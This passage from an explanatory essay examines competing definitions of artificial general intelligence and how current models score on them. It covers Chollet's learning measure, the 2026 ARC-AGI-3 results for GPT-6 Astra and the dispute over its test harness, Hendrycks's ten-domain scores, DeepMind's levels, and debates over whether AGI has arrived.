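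Neither man's forecast about runaway self-improvement has been fully tested. Genewein and colleagues think that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows when diminishing returns will slow it. Yudkowsky has since said that AI might become impressive through more computing power alone, without improving itself, and might stay short of superintelligence for a while.

A mind made of many specific tools can still be broad, which matters for the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis. A cook with a knife, a pan and an oven can make thousands of dishes, although none of the three tools is general-purpose. Hanson and Hassabis could therefore both be right, Hanson about how the mind works and Hassabis about how much it can learn.

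### Is there one scale of intelligence?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both talk about AI reaching or passing "human level", which seems to assume that minds can be ranked by intelligence. Several critics think this assumption is mistaken.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. For example, a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people couldn't do. Kelly added that engineers always face trade-offs, so no mind can be the best on every dimension.

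Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that it is a fallacy to assume that success at narrow tasks is a step along a continuum towards general intelligence. She quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared that assumption to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a Moon landing. In a 2024 article in *Science*, she argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a place in a society, so it may not be a separate quantity that engineers can extract and increase.

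Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, compares definitions of intelligence in his 2024 book *Artificial General Intelligence*. Psychologists mostly compare people with one another, students of animal behaviour look at how a creature copes with its surroundings, and some computer scientists average an agent's success over many environments. A mind that does well by one of these standards could do badly by another.

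Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts human and machine intelligence on one continuum. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, uses it to discuss the path from AGI to superintelligence, and he and his colleagues explain it in detail in a longer report. They base the continuum on Legg and Hutter's score. One point on it is an AI at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and the far end is the uncomputable agent AIXI. Superintelligence lies between them and would have to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything. Genewein and colleagues accept that a real system may be far above people on some tasks and below them on others. They also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could count only the tasks that people care about now or will in future.

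This deals with part of Kelly's objection. Many dimensions can always be combined into one number by choosing how much weight to give each, as a decathlon does with ten events. But the weights can determine the ranking. Suppose a person scores 8 at navigation and 4 at arithmetic, and a machine scores 3 and 10. If the two count equally, the machine has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. If navigation counts double, the person does, 6.7 to 5.3. Kelly is right that the weights don't come from nature, and Leike and Hutter's result about reference computers shows that they don't come from mathematics either.

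Now suppose a second machine scores 9 and 10. It beats the person at both tasks, so it comes out ahead whatever the weights are. Similarly, an AI could beat people at every task they care about even if "intelligence" had a hundred dimensions and no agreed definition.

Kelly's argument about trade-offs is a better reply to this than his argument about dimensions, since it suggests that such a machine can't exist. Trade-offs do limit any single mechanism with fixed resources. But a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre can house thousands of different specialised systems and send each problem to the right one. Such a machine only has to be better than people, not the best possible at anything.

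Mitchell's argument holds in a narrower form. Programs without bodies have now solved hard problems in mathematics and computing, so a body isn't necessary for those. A body may still matter for nursing a patient or calming a frightened child. Mitchell is right that a high average on other tasks is weak evidence that an AI can do these, so it has to be tested on them directly.

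## Definitions of AGI and how current models score on them

Whether today's AI is general depends on the definition, and definitions differ in more than the score they require. Goldfeder and colleagues sort them by whether the AI must already perform tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: all of them, the ones people can do, or just the important ones.

### Chollet's measure of learning

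In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. He thinks skill alone proves little because developers can produce it by giving a program enough built-in rules or practice. Such a program can play superb chess and be unable to learn anything else.

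His formula therefore divides by what the system was given. Leaving out some weights, it averages this quantity over a chosen set of tasks:

(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (priors + experience)

The difficulty of generalizing is the share of the information in the solution that the training examples don't supply. Chollet counts only priors and experience that are relevant to the task, and expresses both as fractions of the information in the solution. Suppose two learners start with priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill at the same difficulty, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other needs 0.6. The formula divides by the sum of priors and experience, which is 0.4 for the first learner and 0.8 for the second, so the first scores twice as high. Like Legg and Hutter's score, the formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly, and someone still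 has to choose the tasks.

Chollet partly agrees with LeCun, since he calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". In one of his examples, people are good at drawing a short route through a dozen dots on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest unvisited dot. LeCun's counting argument didn't include a task like this, which has a pattern that a simple program handles better than people do. But a person who hears the program's rule can apply it immediately, so the weakness is more in what people see at a glance than in what they can learn.

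### GPT-6 Astra and the ARC tests

Chollet also designed a test, now in its third version, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what their actions do and what counts as winning. The games are new to the player and assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is. When the test came out in March, ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs it, reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI.

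ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup called the Provider Adapter. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Testing cost about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter and about $26,000 with the standard setup. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it invented its own shorthand for each game's rules.

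TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score in the standard setup at maximum effort. News reports, including TNW's, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July that Sol scored much higher when it kept its reasoning.

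The higher number seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. The standard setup is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same software. According to Paktechstan's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%.

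Neither number measures everything in Chollet's formula. The games are new, but outsiders don't know how much a model practiced on similar games during training. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) warned in *ARC Prize 2025* that models can overfit to ARC tests through knowledge they already have. A model's score on one version of the test can also be a poor guide to its score on the next. On ARC Prize's results page, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first version, 78.1% on the second and 5.81% on the third, although some of that drop may come from the setup.

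ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's result a major milestone but repeated that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The efficiency comparison also depends on whether you count actions or energy. Astra used fewer actions than most people, but ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game.

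The foundation wants its tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, so it replaces each one as models master it. Paktechstan reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can create new ideas. This could change what the series measures, because ordinary people could solve the earlier puzzles but rarely invent anything important.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

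LeCun and his co-authors also want to measure learning, specifically how quickly an AI learns new skills. They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks outside the human range. They say the definition is "most similar to Chollet's", but they object to calling it general and reject his view that progress should be benchmarked against human intelligence.

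Definitions of AGI seem to need human benchmarks, because no one can show that an AI exceeds humans without first measuring humans. There is a better case for adding tasks beyond those humans do than for dropping human benchmarks, since a test limited to human tasks would miss an AI's most useful abilities.

Measuring speed alone also brings back the problem Chollet was trying to solve. A model that practised on a thousand similar puzzles will learn the next one quickly, and so will a model that is good at working out unfamiliar puzzles. To tell them apart, we need to know what each had seen before. Speed could also be counted in seconds, examples or attempts. TNW reports that on the games Astra solved in both setups, the adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster, although the model was the same.

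Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't precisely defined "utility", which is the most serious gap in their definition. They included the term to rule out an endless supply of useless tasks. They mention economic value and societal agreement as options but leave the choice to others, saying it makes little difference to their argument.

But it affects whether anyone can use the definition. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", because evaluators would have to test an ever-growing list of tasks. The list of useful tasks in their own definition keeps growing too. They could answer that evaluators only need to test how fast an AI adapts to a sample of those tasks. That would be much more practical, but choosing a fair sample requires some agreement about what is on the full list.

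### Hendrycks's ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on what an AI can already do. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". It bases its test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test scores. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow ones such as mentally rotating a shape below those.

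The test has ten broad domains worth 10 points each. Evaluators divide those points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. The total is the AGI score, and 100% means AGI. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published these results:

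| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are more than a year old, and at least some of them would be higher for current models. For example, GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, which involves working out an unstated rule from feedback, but Astra does something very similar in the ARC games.

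Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total score can hide a missing ability. An AI could score 90% and still be unable to store new memories, a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. The total also depends on the choice to weight the scores equally and add them. Multiplying them instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to make up for a weakness. For example, developers can put an entire codebase into a model's context, the text it can work with, so that it doesn't have to remember the code. This is expensive, and it fails when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience. Astra's adapter looks like a milder case. Keeping its reasoning for the length of a game helped a lot, but that doesn't show that Astra could learn a job over several months.

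Goldfeder and colleagues call this definition inconsistent because human cognition isn't general, and too narrow because it stops at human abilities. The first objection is to the name and doesn't affect the scores. A bigger problem is that the underlying theory, like g, can overlook abilities that nearly everyone has. Hendrycks and colleagues include some of these, such as noticing that a video is physically impossible. They deliberately leave out movement and touch, which are among the skills LeCun says people undervalue because they come easily.

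### Google DeepMind's levels and the Einstein test

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) treats AGI as a matter of degree and rates performance and generality separately. "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks, "competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult, and higher levels go up to AI that outperforms everyone. The paper rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging. In 2026 the company added a framework of ten cognitive faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and proposed comparing AI with a representative sample of adults on each. Like the profile that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, this would show where a model is weak.

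Goldfeder and colleagues quote Hassabis describing AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". His Einstein test is much harder. Developers would train a model only on what people knew before Einstein's work and see whether it could discover relativity. Almost no human would pass, so failing can't show that a mind lacks general intelligence in the ordinary sense. The test makes more sense given that Hassabis counts the greatest human discoveries as part of what a brain can do. Even so, passing would show great originality in physics, and evaluators would still need other tests to find out how broad the model's abilities were.

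### Does uneven ability count against generality?

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. That month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. AI researchers call such unevenness within a single system jaggedness. Claude and Astra are different systems, so the contrast is better evidence of unevenness across AI than within either model. GPT-5 is a clearer example of jaggedness, scoring 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories.

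People's abilities are uneven too. Most number theorists, for example, would struggle to run a restaurant kitchen. If this kind of unevenness ruled out general intelligence, no human would have it.

Human unevenness depends heavily on what each person has practised, though. A number theorist who took a job in a kitchen would improve over the following months. A model can learn from its instructions and notes, but if it has no lasting way to store experience, it may be no better at the job after six months than after a day. An inability to improve therefore matters more for practical breadth than a low score does. GPT-5's zero for memory storage is stronger evidence against generality than its weakness at, say, judging music. Astra's 61 successes are some evidence for breadth, since a narrow language program couldn't have controlled a robot.

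Goldfeder and colleagues think that jagged specialists are the right thing to build. They doubt that a single system with limited resources could beat specialists at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry. Their main example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind designed and trained to predict protein structures.

They make an exception for general models that specialize internally, for instance by sending different questions to different parts of the network. This makes the prediction hard to test, because they can say that any general model that beats the specialists is specialized internally.

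The 2026 ARC contest allows a rough comparison between general models and systems entered specifically for these puzzles. Paktechstan reports that the winning entry for ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, and ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. On ARC-AGI-3, the contest winner scored 72.56%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 even in the standard setup. The gaps are weak evidence because the test sets and computing budgets differed, but the general models showed no obvious disadvantage. The winning entries could, however, run offline.

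Specialists are likely to outperform generalists when the task is known in advance and computing power is scarce. Generalists have the advantage when the next task could be almost anything, or when practice at one task helps with others. SAI is supposed to be good at learning new tasks, so it would need much of the generalist's ability before it could produce any specialists.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

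Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the leading language models had the most important parts of AGI. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many faults. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues made a similar case in *Nature* in 2026, arguing that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or the ability to do everything, because no person meets those standards.

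Both articles argue persuasively that language models can do many different things, but their case for AGI is less persuasive if AGI also requires models to learn from experience and retain what they learn. By the measure that Hendrycks and colleagues use, the models of 2023 were only about a quarter of the way to AGI.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Performance on games with no instructions is poor evidence that a system meets this definition. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work. That result would have been the most relevant to OpenAI's definition, though the company may still be right about Astra.

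Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the Hendrycks definition, was impressed by Astra but disputed Brockman's claim. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where a computer can check the answer. Alpöge's proof fits that expectation, since software can check a formal proof line by line. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI.

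Some leaders of AI companies have moved away from the term "AGI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that it wasn't very useful because people define it in so many ways. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "powerful AI", and has written that "AGI" is imprecise and has too much science fiction baggage. These are good reasons, given how much the definitions differ. OpenAI also had a financial interest in the definition, because some of Microsoft's rights under their agreement long depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that the two companies had considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. That interest doesn't show that Altman's stated reason was insincere, and Anthropic had no part in the agreement.
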